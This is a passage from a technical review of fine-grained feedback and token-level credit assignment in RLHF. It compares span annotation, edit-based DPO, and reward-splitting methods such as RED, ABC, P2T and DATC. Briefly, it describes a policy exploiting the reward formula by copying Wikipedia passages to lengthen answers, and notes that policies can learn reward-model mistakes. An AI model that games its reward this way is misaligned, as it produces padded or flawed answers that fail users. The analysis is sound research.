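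Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with whole-text scores and 0.081 after training with sentence scores. Sentence-level training also produced more fluent text by an automatic measure, and toxicity fell faster during training. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about long answers. Wu and colleagues also tuned the two versions separately and ended up with a weaker penalty for drift from the original model in the sentence-level version, so the location of the reward was not the only difference between them.

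Human judges compared answers to 200 test questions from two question-answering models, one trained with Fine-Grained RLHF and the other on rankings by the same workers of four answers to each question. They found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages in the Fine-Grained RLHF answers, which were also more complete on 39 questions and less complete on 19. Overall, the judges preferred the Fine-Grained RLHF answer on 61 questions and the other model's on 49, with 90 ties, a margin that chance could easily produce. However, the other model had been trained on this kind of overall judgement.

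We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from locating the errors, because fine-grained training also distinguished between kinds of error, and its completeness reward applied to the whole answer.

The reward models made many mistakes. The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, so it would give a reward with the wrong sign to more than one sentence in five, or about one per five-sentence answer. About 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so a model that labeled every sentence error-free would have been right nearly as often. The relevance model classified 69.6% of segments correctly. Its errors mostly involved background information that some workers considered useful and others didn't.

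The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary preference model, not far above chance. Wu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that people judge a long answer more consistently when they look for one kind of fault. The result supports asking people narrower questions, even if they don't mark where the fault is.

### Rewards that pull against each other

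The three rewards conflicted. Early in training, the relevance score rose and the completeness score fell, and after about 250 steps both trends reversed. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average length of an answer grew from 102 to 179, because the policy copied large parts of the Wikipedia passages. When they removed the factual model, the policy's answers were more direct, but they used the passages less and included more made-up information.

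The copying is unsurprising given the reward formula. Each extra sentence earns another 0.5 if the factual model accepts it, and a further 0.3 if the relevance model does too. This bonus is not a difference of potentials, so unlike the toxicity rewards, it can change which policy is best.

The developer also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length from 110 to 75, but also lowered the share of sentences that the factual model accepted from 86% to 76%. Marked spans don't show which version people would prefer, but a whole-response rating contains that information because the user has already weighed the answer's faults against its merits.

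A list of error types can also leave out things people care about. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with AI-generated images. They trained one reward model directly on people's overall satisfaction with about 5,000 images. Other models predicted separate attributes, such as distortion or whether the image showed the right objects, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's judgements better, and its labels would also cost less if each attribute cost as much to label as an overall rating.

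Detailed feedback did help in a second, artificial test, where Collins and colleagues knew which attributes mattered. In the first test, another AI model supplied the attribute labels instead of people, so poor labels may explain part of the failure. The study also concerns what is wrong with an image, not where, so it is stronger evidence against Wu and colleagues' error types than against marking passages.

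Both models that Wu and colleagues trained had fewer than a billion parameters, which was small even in 2023, but later work has used larger ones. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) compared a detailed factual reward with one that gave 1 to an error-free answer and 0 to any other. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the detailed reward produced more faithful answers and steadier training, though no person marked any spans. Of the remaining errors, 55% were omitted dates or periods, which leave nothing in the answer to mark.

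### Rewriting what people dislike

A reward model trained on people's marks can misapply what it learned to new answers. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) avoided using a reward model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They turned each mark into an edit and trained the language model directly on the text before and after the edit.

GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each question. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "it's too wordy" or "it states something that's factually wrong". They then chose the better of the two answers (an A/B judgement). The dataset covers 277 answers, with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked passages.

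The same Llama model then rewrote each answer. Its prompt contained the answer, the annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document, and instructed it to fix one disliked passage at a time from left to right. CH-Wang and colleagues discarded chains of edits that changed too much in one step and generated new ones. This gave 277 chains containing 1,303 edits. Each edit supplies a training pair, with the earlier version as the worse answer and the later version as the better one.

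Such pairs locate a fault by subtraction. DPO works on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, measured against the frozen copy:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Suppose two rice answers are identical except that one gives three days and the other three weeks. Every token before that point appears in both sums with the same context, so it cancels exactly. The sentences on reheating follow slightly different text, so they cancel only approximately. Most of the training signal therefore falls on "days" and "weeks", and the model also learns what to write instead, which it can't learn from a thumbs-down or a highlight. But training on nearly identical pairs can also make the good version less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement. CH-Wang and colleagues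 found that DPO sometimes broke down completely on their single edits, and they used a variant called APO-down for all the edited data.

They compared several ways of using the annotations. Elo ratings summarise how often each trained model's answers won in head-to-head comparisons.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from human judges | Difference from the top model, 95% interval | Elo from an automatic judge |
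|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| A/B judgements | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit of each answer | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original answer and finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Single edits, reduced to 277 | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
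| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The top model leads the one trained on A/B judgements by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The interval is wide (about 51% to 81%) because human judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 questions. An automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons and separated the two models clearly. The last three rows differ too little to mean much, so training on each edit separately may offer no advantage over training on the original answer and its finished rewrite.

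Unlike the models trained on edits, the model trained on A/B judgements did not start by imitating finished rewrites. This probably matters little, since imitation alone barely changed the original model's rating.

A bigger uncertainty is how much the human marks contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test having Llama rewrite its answers without marks, or with comments that had no location. Models can find some errors on their own. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in AI answers to difficult questions and asked other models to improve them. A model with 8 billion parameters fixed 43% of the planted errors without feedback and 78% with it. Some of the gain in the Elo table might therefore have been possible without annotators.

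The marks were also coarse, averaging roughly 80 words per highlight and covering about 115,000 words in total. A highlight of that length would cover about half of the rice answer. The rewriting model then had to use the ticked reasons to narrow down the fault, and it could edit outside the highlight if that helped.

### What marking costs

The full procedure took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for an A/B judgement alone. In the extra 36 seconds, they made about ten highlights and ticked about forty reasons. This is plausible only if comparing two long answers already takes most of the effort, which is how CH-Wang and colleagues explain it. The increase would not be as small for someone who had no need to compare answers, such as an ordinary user.

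CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure produces about ten training pairs in the time it takes to produce one by A/B judgement. They warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support the warning, since cutting the edits from 1,303 to 277 made little difference.

Wu and colleagues also found that marking errors and ranking answers each took about six minutes per question. In that time workers could mark one answer or rank four, so marking took about four times as long per answer.

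### Other ways to record a fault

People can also correct the text themselves. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had annotators repair false statements in AI descriptions of images. They collected 1,400 examples with an average of 2.65 corrections in 64 words. When training on the pairs, they gave corrected tokens five times the weight of the rest:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

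Here $y_u$ is the unchanged text, $y_c$ is the corrected text, $\gamma$ is 5, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps longer answers from scoring higher. A corrected 20-token sentence in a 200-token answer would then carry 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

Training with the extra weight cut the share of answers containing a false statement from 74.7% to 55.5%. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%, or about three more false answers in a test of 146. The extra weight added little, as one would expect if DPO's subtraction already concentrates training on the corrected words. The corrections themselves seem to have mattered more, since a model trained on only 200 of them did about as well as one trained on 2,200 overall rankings. However, the rankings came from another project and may have differed in quality.

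Mathematical solutions come in steps, so annotators don't have to decide where a span begins. In PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, people labelled individual steps of AI-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses a later dataset, ProcessBench, in which people marked only the first wrong step. Marking only that step avoids arguments about later steps that are wrong only because they build on the first error. This works better for a proof than for the rice answer, where the advice on reheating doesn't depend on the storage time.

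Some recent projects leave part or all of the marking to AI. In *JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural errors, a language model proposes faulty spans and people review them. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o alone marks up to two good and two poor phrases in each summary. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues found that language models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less.

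### Why annotators mark different spans

The four annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' data agreed moderately on which answer was better, scoring 0.47 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. The researchers say they never asked anyone to mark every fault, so annotators may have left out marks they would have accepted as reasonable if shown them. This is a fair point, but the researchers did not test it by showing annotators one another's marks.

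Exact agreement is also a very strict test. A 200-token answer contains 20,100 possible continuous spans. If one person marks "three weeks" and another marks the whole 20-token sentence containing it, they have found the same fault but don't agree exactly. Measuring overlap would also give them a low score. If "three weeks" is two tokens, it covers only 10% of the sentence, which gives an F1 score of 0.18 out of 1, even though the two people agree completely at the sentence level.

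Studies in other fields show the same pattern. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) gives examples from research papers. In some, annotators noticed the same problem but marked passages of different lengths, and in others, one annotator marked nothing. It was especially hard to settle where an unsupported claim began and ended. In translation, where annotators work from the original text, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that the overlap between people's error marks had an F1 score of at most 0.51.

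Differences in the length of marked passages matter little if a developer converts the marks to whole sentences, as Wu and colleagues did. Missed errors are a bigger problem. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid trained annotators to mark unsupported statements in 17,790 AI answers and summaries based on supplied documents. Two annotators checked each response, with a third review when they differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

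However, later checks found many more errors than the original annotators had marked. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a second annotation of 408 of the responses, which raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Their own review of 2,675 responses found 1.68 times as many cases as the original labels. Some of the increase may come from stricter rules or from splitting long spans, but two annotators can evidently agree because both missed the same error.

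The effect of a missed error depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models to treat every unmarked segment, apart from a few exclusions, as sound text, so a missed falsehood trains the factual model to reward similar ones. In a before-and-after pair, a missed falsehood appears in both versions and its effect mostly cancels, so training on the pair does little to encourage or discourage it. In the initial stage of imitating finished rewrites, however, the model learns to reproduce whatever errors remain.

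### Annotators are not the users who clicked

Annotators work under conditions that few users share. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification task and chose 15 workers. They gave these workers the relevant Wikipedia passages and a human-written answer. Niu and colleagues hired people with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects, at $25 an hour. CH-Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to imagine they had asked the question themselves.

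These conditions make annotators better at finding some faults. Someone with food-safety guidance at hand will mark "three weeks", even if the user missed it. But the annotator doesn't know that the user wanted a single sentence, or had already said that the rice was frozen.

Annotators also follow the project's definition of a fault. Niu and colleagues had annotators mark statements that were not in the supplied documents, even if they were true. An example is a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, which a user would probably be glad to know. They tagged such cases separately because some developers would not count them as errors.

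Many real complaints concern only the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted negative feedback from real conversations and had a language model decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model decided that only 47.9% should, and a person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. An annotator who saw only the original question would have no reason to mark the cheese in the recipe as a fault.

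CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that users could mark spans themselves, as a richer alternative to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The annotator would then be the person who was dissatisfied, but marking spans takes more effort, and users rarely click even one button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined feedback tools in 32 AI products and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Most of the tools started with a two-way vote. Even for a feature that produced only one item, users disagreed on whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature.

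Frik and colleagues also asked eBay staff to assess existing tools. The staff thought that separate buttons for different parts of a response could still confuse people and would take more effort. But most of the users liked a short list of ready-made reasons. A reason such as "inaccurate" or "too long" can show whether there is a faulty sentence to look for, though not which sentence it is.

Without marks from users, a developer can train a detector on annotators' marks and run it on the answers that users disliked. The detector predicts what an annotator would have marked. If the user clicked thumbs-down because the rice answer was too long, the detector will still flag the three-week claim. Correcting that claim would improve the answer but would not address the user's complaint.

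## How can a reward model's single score be divided among tokens?

A developer who has a reward model can look for the fault without collecting any marks. The model gives an answer one score, but it processes every token to calculate that score. The intermediate results show which tokens affected the score, and several methods convert these results into credit for each token.

Most reward models are language models with a different final layer. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then updates these lists layer by layer until each one summarises the text up to that token. A small component called the score head converts the last token's list into the score. Suppose the rice answer scores −0.7.

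### Scoring the answer as it grows

The score head also works on earlier tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, used this to score every opening of an answer, known as a prefix. One pass through the model is enough, because each token's list depends only on that token and the text before it. A token's credit is the change in score when it is added:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

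Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the question and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The intermediate scores cancel when the credits are added, so the total is the score of the whole answer minus the score of the question with no answer. That second score is the same for every answer to the question, so RED preserves the ranking of answers, as RUDDER does.

For the rice answer, suppose the question alone scores zero. Adding up the token credits within each sentence gives:

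| Sentence | Score after it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cool the rice quickly | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2. Seal it in a container | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3. It keeps for three weeks | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| 4. First reheating sentence | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 5. Second reheating sentence | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

The false sentence gets by far the most blame, and three sound sentences get positive credit even though the answer scored badly. Uniform credit can't make these distinctions. But the last sentence gets −0.3 although nothing is wrong with it.

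Training doesn't use these credits in isolation. A reinforcement learning algorithm also holds a token responsible for what follows it, so it adds later credits to the token's own. If it adds them in full, each sentence receives the final score minus the score just before that sentence:

$$-0.7,\quad -0.9,\quad -1.2,\quad -0.1,\quad -0.3$$

The advice to seal the container now gets −0.9. In effect, RED subtracts the prefix score as a baseline. This adds no bias over many fresh answers, but it can leave a lot of blame on the wrong tokens in any one answer. PPO reduces this by giving later rewards less weight and subtracting its own network's forecasts. Li and colleagues also prove that if those forecasts were exact, RED would leave every token's advantage unchanged. RED can therefore help only by compensating for errors in the forecasts, which are always present in practice.

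The original tests of RED used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from each trained model with answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. On general questions, LLaMA-7B trained with ordinary PPO won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5%. With RED, it won 59.5% and lost 20.5%.

RED's results were weaker for newer models. With RED, Llama 3 won more often (44.5% against 38.0%) but also lost more often (31.5% against 25.5%), so its lead over the starting model barely changed. Qwen2.5's lead shrank slightly. The reward model's scores rose for all three models, so a higher score didn't reliably mean better answers as judged by GPT-4. On summaries, RED increased the lead for LLaMA and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama 3.

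Li and colleagues also added random noise to each token's credit. The noise was as large as the normal spread of credits within an answer, and they adjusted the last token's credit to keep the total unchanged. RED still outperformed PPO trained with a single final reward. They take this as evidence that the division need not be optimal. The result also suggests that much of RED's benefit may come from giving frequent rewards rather than from assigning them to the right tokens.

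### What does the score of half an answer mean?

RED looks much like RUDDER, but RUDDER trains its network to predict the final reward from every partial sequence, while RED uses a reward model trained only to compare finished answers.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished answers any scores and still fit its training data perfectly. In their example, the model scores every unfinished answer at zero and gives the real score only at the last token. RED would then put the whole −0.7 on the rice answer's last token, which is no better than the single final reward RED was meant to replace.

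Real reward models are less extreme, because what they learn from finished answers partly carries over to unfinished ones. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on pairs of chat answers with known human preferences. When the reward models saw only the first 5 tokens of each answer, they scored the preferred one higher in 57% of pairs. With the first 50 tokens, they did so in 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

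Xie and colleagues consider 100% the ideal. That seems too strict, since two answers may be equally good after five tokens and differ only later. They also found that the reward models agreed with strong language models more than 65% of the time about which opening was better in itself. This suggests that a reward model mostly scores the text so far rather than predicting how the answer will turn out, and RUDDER's division needs that prediction.

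In the rice answer, a model that judges only the text so far may give the early prefixes low scores because they don't mention reheating. The fourth sentence's +0.2 could then be credit for adding that information. But if the answer never warns about rice left out overnight, the model may not apply the penalty until the answer ends, since the warning could still come. The last sentence would then receive a penalty for something missing from the whole answer, which could explain its −0.3.

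For problems with a checkable solution, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a prefix score more precisely, as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the text so far. By this definition, a false storage time lowers the score as soon as it appears, unless the policy often corrects such errors later.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a partial response by the score of its best possible completion. This is useful for steering a model as it writes, but would be a strange way to assign blame. Each new token can only narrow the possible completions, so the best score can only fall or stay the same, and no token could receive positive credit. The false storage time might lower the score only slightly, because the best completion could immediately correct it.

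Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes of answers, labeling every prefix of a preferred answer as preferred. They show that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the scores of two prefixes give the probability that one will lead to a better answer than the other. Xie and colleagues also train on pairs of prefixes, but discard pairs where a second reward model disagrees with the label inherited from the full answers. Both methods bring prefix scores closer to forecasts of the full answer's quality, but they require further training, while RED's main attraction is that it needs none.

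### Order and contradiction

Prefix differences depend on the order of the sentences. Suppose an answer about rice contains two warnings about food poisoning. Either warning alone would raise the score by 0.4, but both together raise it by 0.5. The earlier warning gets +0.4 and the later one gets +0.1. If the model had written them in the other order, the two warnings would swap credits.

This is partly reasonable for training. The first warning is already there when the model writes the second, so adding another is worth only 0.1. But order should matter less when the aim is to find which passage made the answer good or bad. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging over every order in which the passages could be added, which removes the dependence on order but requires many more scores.

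Contradictions are a more serious problem. Suppose the third sentence gives three weeks as the storage time, and the fifth correctly warns the user to throw the rice away after a few days. If the reward model can't detect that three weeks is too long, its score drops only when the fifth sentence contradicts the third. The scores after each sentence might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, so the last sentence gets −0.8 and the false one gets +0.2. Training would then discourage the only correct statement about storage and encourage the false one.

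More knowledge would help the reward model detect a false claim when it first appears. But if two sentences conflict and each is defensible alone, the score for a prefix that ends before the second sentence can't reflect the conflict. At best, a model that forecasts well would lower the score early if the first sentence made a later conflict likely.

### Reading the attention weights

Chan and colleagues used a different by-product of the reward model, its attention weights. Transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, update each token's list using a weighted average of information from the tokens in view. The attention weights determine how much each token contributes, and they are never negative and add up to one.

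The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights that the last token uses in the final layer. The layer has several sets of weights, so ABC averages them and then rescales them to add up to one over the answer's tokens. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting weight on token $t$ and $r_C$ is the score of the complete answer, the token's credit is

$$\hat r_t = \alpha_t\, r_C$$

ABC can combine these per-token rewards with the ordinary reward at the last token while keeping the total equal to $r_C$. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model already calculates the weights.

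If the false sentence has 40% of the attention, it gets 40% of the −0.7 score, or −0.28. The remaining −0.42 falls on the sound sentences. No sentence can get positive credit in an answer with a negative score, because attention weights are never negative. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that a mix of good and bad parts brings the total score closer to zero, which weakens both the misplaced credit and the penalty for the false claim.

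Cao and colleagues raise two further objections. Attention is not designed to measure how much a token contributed to the result, and researchers disagree about whether it does. The final layer's weights also miss much of the processing in earlier layers. For example, by that layer the list for the full stop after "three weeks" may already contain a summary of the sentence, so the full stop could get more weight than the false words.

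In its original tests, ABC trained GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews in fewer than half the steps of ordinary training. In a test on a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, an automatic judge preferred the ABC-trained chatbot's answers to those of a model trained the ordinary way 69.3% of the time.

Chan and colleagues included a useful comparison that spread the final reward evenly over all the tokens. The figures are average rewards during training:

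| Task | Single final reward | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chat | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For chat, spreading the score evenly across tokens accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77 gain, although it contains no information about where the fault is. The even spread also kept training stable on film reviews of up to 160 tokens, a length at which training with a single final reward often failed. The attention weights themselves gave a large benefit only on the film reviews.

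Other researchers later tested ABC, with mixed results. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found modest gains over a single final reward on two sets of chat questions. The win rate against the starting model rose from 48.7% to 51.4% on one set and from 57.6% to 61.4% on the other. Li and colleagues found that ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on general questions. With Llama 3, the ABC-trained model's answers lost to the starting model's 52.5% of the time and won 28%.

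Koo and colleagues also tried SHAP and LIME, two standard techniques that estimate each token's effect on a score by masking parts of the text. These estimates can be negative, but the method converts them into positive shares of the reward, giving larger shares to tokens that raise the score. If the total reward is negative, the most harmful token gets the smallest part of the penalty. Their answers mostly had positive scores, so this may have had little effect on their results, but it would matter for a disliked answer such as the one about rice.

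### Estimating the effect of replacing a token

A more direct test is to replace a token with one that means nothing and see how the score changes. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the influence of token $i$ as

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

where $E$ contains the embeddings of the whole text and $E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}$ is the same except that a null token replaces token $i$. A negative value means that the token lowered the score. Measuring this for every token of the rice answer would take 200 extra runs of the reward model, so their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), estimates it:

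$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R(E)$ measures how fast the score changes with each number in the token's embedding. Multiplying it by the difference between the real and null embeddings estimates the effect of replacing one with the other. One forward and one backward pass through the model provide the gradients for all 200 tokens.

This estimate can avoid the contradiction problem if the model scores the whole answer at once. Changing either storage time would resolve the conflict, so the gradients can attribute the low score to both. But the estimate assumes the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. Reward models are highly nonlinear, so a small change to "weeks" may affect the score very differently from removing the word.

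P2T doesn't use these influences directly as rewards. It was built for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and it gives token $i$ in step $s$ the reward

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}$$

where $R_s$ is the step's score and $\eta$ is usually 0.5. P2T then adds this reward to the token's ordinary GRPO advantage. The formula changes the rewards only slightly when a step is long. If we treat the rice answer as one step scored −0.7, a token with 10% of all the influence gets −0.735 and a token with no influence gets −0.7.

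The absolute values also remove the sign, which distinguishes a fault from a strength. This is a serious limitation for locating blame, because in a badly scored answer, a token that strongly raised the score gets a larger penalty than one that had no effect. Wu, Tan and colleagues tried keeping the sign, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative rewards were out of balance, and leave a better use of the sign to future work.

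P2T worked well on the mathematics it was designed for. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO averaged 48.0% over seven tests. Adding the step scores raised this by 2.6 points to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens raised it by another 3.2 points to 53.8%.

But the result depended on the choice of null token. A padding token that almost never appears inside an answer worked best. A token that marks the end of a chat turn gave 50.3%, slightly worse than not dividing the step scores. Wu, Tan and colleagues think this is because the end marker indicates whether a response is complete, which affects the response's score.

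### Following the policy's own update

Penalizing "weeks" during training shifts probability to other words rather than removing the token, so the score improves only if those words are better. The policy's probabilities show which alternatives would become more likely.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, combine these probabilities with the reward model's gradients. Their method, DATC, first estimates how much better or worse each possible token $b$ would be than the policy's average choice at position $t$:

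$$C_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t} R^\top \Big( W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\, W_c \Big)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the policy's probability for token $c$, and $W_b$ is the reward model's embedding of token $b$. DATC then estimates how the score would change if training made the token that the policy actually wrote, $a_t$, more likely:

$$d_t = \frac{p_t(a_t)\, C_t(a_t) - S_t}{\sigma}, \qquad S_t = \sum_b C_t(b)\, p_t(b)^2$$

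where $\sigma$ is the scale GRPO uses to standardise rewards, and $S_t$ accounts for the way all the probabilities at that position shift together. A negative $d_t$ means that making the token less likely should raise the score. Finally, DATC divides the answer's advantage $A$ among its $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde A_t = A\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\, \text{softmax}_t(A d_t / \tau)$$

The softmax function turns the estimates into positive shares that add up to one, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are. In an answer with a negative advantage, tokens with a negative $d_t$ get a larger share of the penalty.

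All the weights are positive, so every token in a disliked answer still gets a penalty. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.25 and 4, with an average of 1. The rice answer's advantage of −1.73 could become anything from −0.43 to −6.92 at a given token. Even if DATC gave all 20 tokens of the false sentence the maximum weight, they would get only 40% of the total penalty, up from 10% under uniform credit. Most of the penalty would still fall on sound sentences.

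DATC also tends to assign little blame to confident errors. Suppose the policy considers only "weeks" and "days", the reward model's estimates for them are −1 and +1, and $\sigma$ is 1. If the policy gives "weeks" a probability of 0.4, $d_t$ is −0.58. If it gives "weeks" a probability of 0.9, $d_t$ is only −0.04, though the word is equally false. The smaller magnitude correctly reflects how little one small update can achieve there, but DATC can therefore give less weight to the tokens that training already changes least.

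### How the methods compare

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO, P2T and RED on Qwen3-14B-Base. They first trained the model briefly on 2,500 good answers. They then trained it with each method, using the same 2,000 questions, the same reward model and eight answers per question. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval and the more difficult Arena-Hard.

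| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| GRPO (uniform credit) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.6% | 27.0% |

The most informative control randomly shuffles DATC's weights among the tokens of each answer. This keeps the training signal just as uneven but changes which tokens get the credit. The shuffled version did worse than uniform credit, while DATC's original placement did much better, so DATC's gain depends on where it puts the credit. The noise test of RED and the even spread in the ABC experiments gave no such evidence. However, the control does not show that the weights match what a person would mark, because DATC places them according to the reward model's gradients.

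Hu and colleagues also removed the part of $d_t$ that depends on direction and kept only the size of the gradients. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5%, well below the starting model's. They conclude that direction is essential, but this result may exaggerate how much it matters. Disliked answers have a negative advantage, and multiplying it by the sizes, which are always positive, gives the most weight to the tokens with the smallest effect, where the penalty is least useful.

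People also preferred DATC's answers. For each of 120 questions, seven evaluators picked the best of four anonymous answers, and the method with the most votes won the question. DATC won 65% of the questions, GRPO 16.7%, P2T 15% and RED 3.3%. DATC's answers were also shorter than GRPO's late in training, so its lead is unlikely to come from judges favouring longer answers.

The gains were much smaller on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B. DATC raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 72.8% to 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three training runs. On this evidence, DATC made little or no difference to a model that was already good. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B improved more, from 21.6% to 27.1%. DATC increased total computing time by 5.7% to 9.1% in the four settings that Hu and colleagues tested, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

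Hu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and used the competing methods outside their original settings. Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO and a related algorithm that also lets later rewards count towards earlier tokens, so RED's results may depend on how one adapts it to GRPO. Wu, Tan and colleagues designed P2T to divide the scores of individual steps in mathematical solutions, but the reward model here scored whole answers to general questions. P2T's result is almost the same as GRPO's, as one would expect if P2T's formula barely changes the rewards in a long answer. The comparison is good evidence for DATC on this model, but weaker evidence that RED and P2T are poor methods in general.

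DATC's estimates also treat the probabilities at each position as if training could change them independently, but in a real network, an update at one token affects the others. Hu and colleagues tested this simplification with 100 single updates from the same starting point. They calculated how much more the reward should rise with DATC than with GRPO, first ignoring the shared parameters and then including them. The calculated rise was larger with DATC every time, and the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.62. This supports the method, though both estimates rely on the same reward-model gradients and neither measures the quality of new answers.

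### The reward model's mistakes

All these methods divide the reward model's score, not the user's rating. Like a detector trained on annotators' marks, they may point to the false storage time when the user objected to the length. The reward model might even score the answer highly, and RED's credits would then add up to a positive number despite the thumbs-down.

The methods also can't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the model gives an answer the same score whether the storage time is three days or three weeks, replacing one with the other changes nothing, and the score doesn't fall when the false number appears. If the model has learned to mark down a harmless closing line because it often appears in bad answers, the score falls at that line and the gradients may point to it too. A method can then locate the drop in score correctly but identify the wrong sentence as the problem.

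With real ratings spread evenly across tokens, any undeserved penalty on the closing line would average out over enough fresh answers. A reward model that wrongly gives the line a low score will penalise it every time, so generating more answers won't help. This happens even if the reward model's score is spread evenly, but dividing the score more precisely can make the policy learn the mistake faster. Chan and colleagues warn that ABC could make this kind of over-fitting worse, though they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

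The quality of the reward model can matter as much as the method. When Wu, Tan and colleagues tried P2T with three process reward models, average accuracy ranged from 50.0% with the weakest to 53.8% with the best. Giving every token its step's score from the best model, without P2T, reached 50.6%, so P2T with the weakest model did worse than this simpler method. In mathematics, a developer can detect a weak reward model by checking the final answers. It is harder to detect that a reward model has learned the wrong reasons why users dislike an answer, because users click without giving a reason.

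## Can a model learn token scores from whole-response labels alone?

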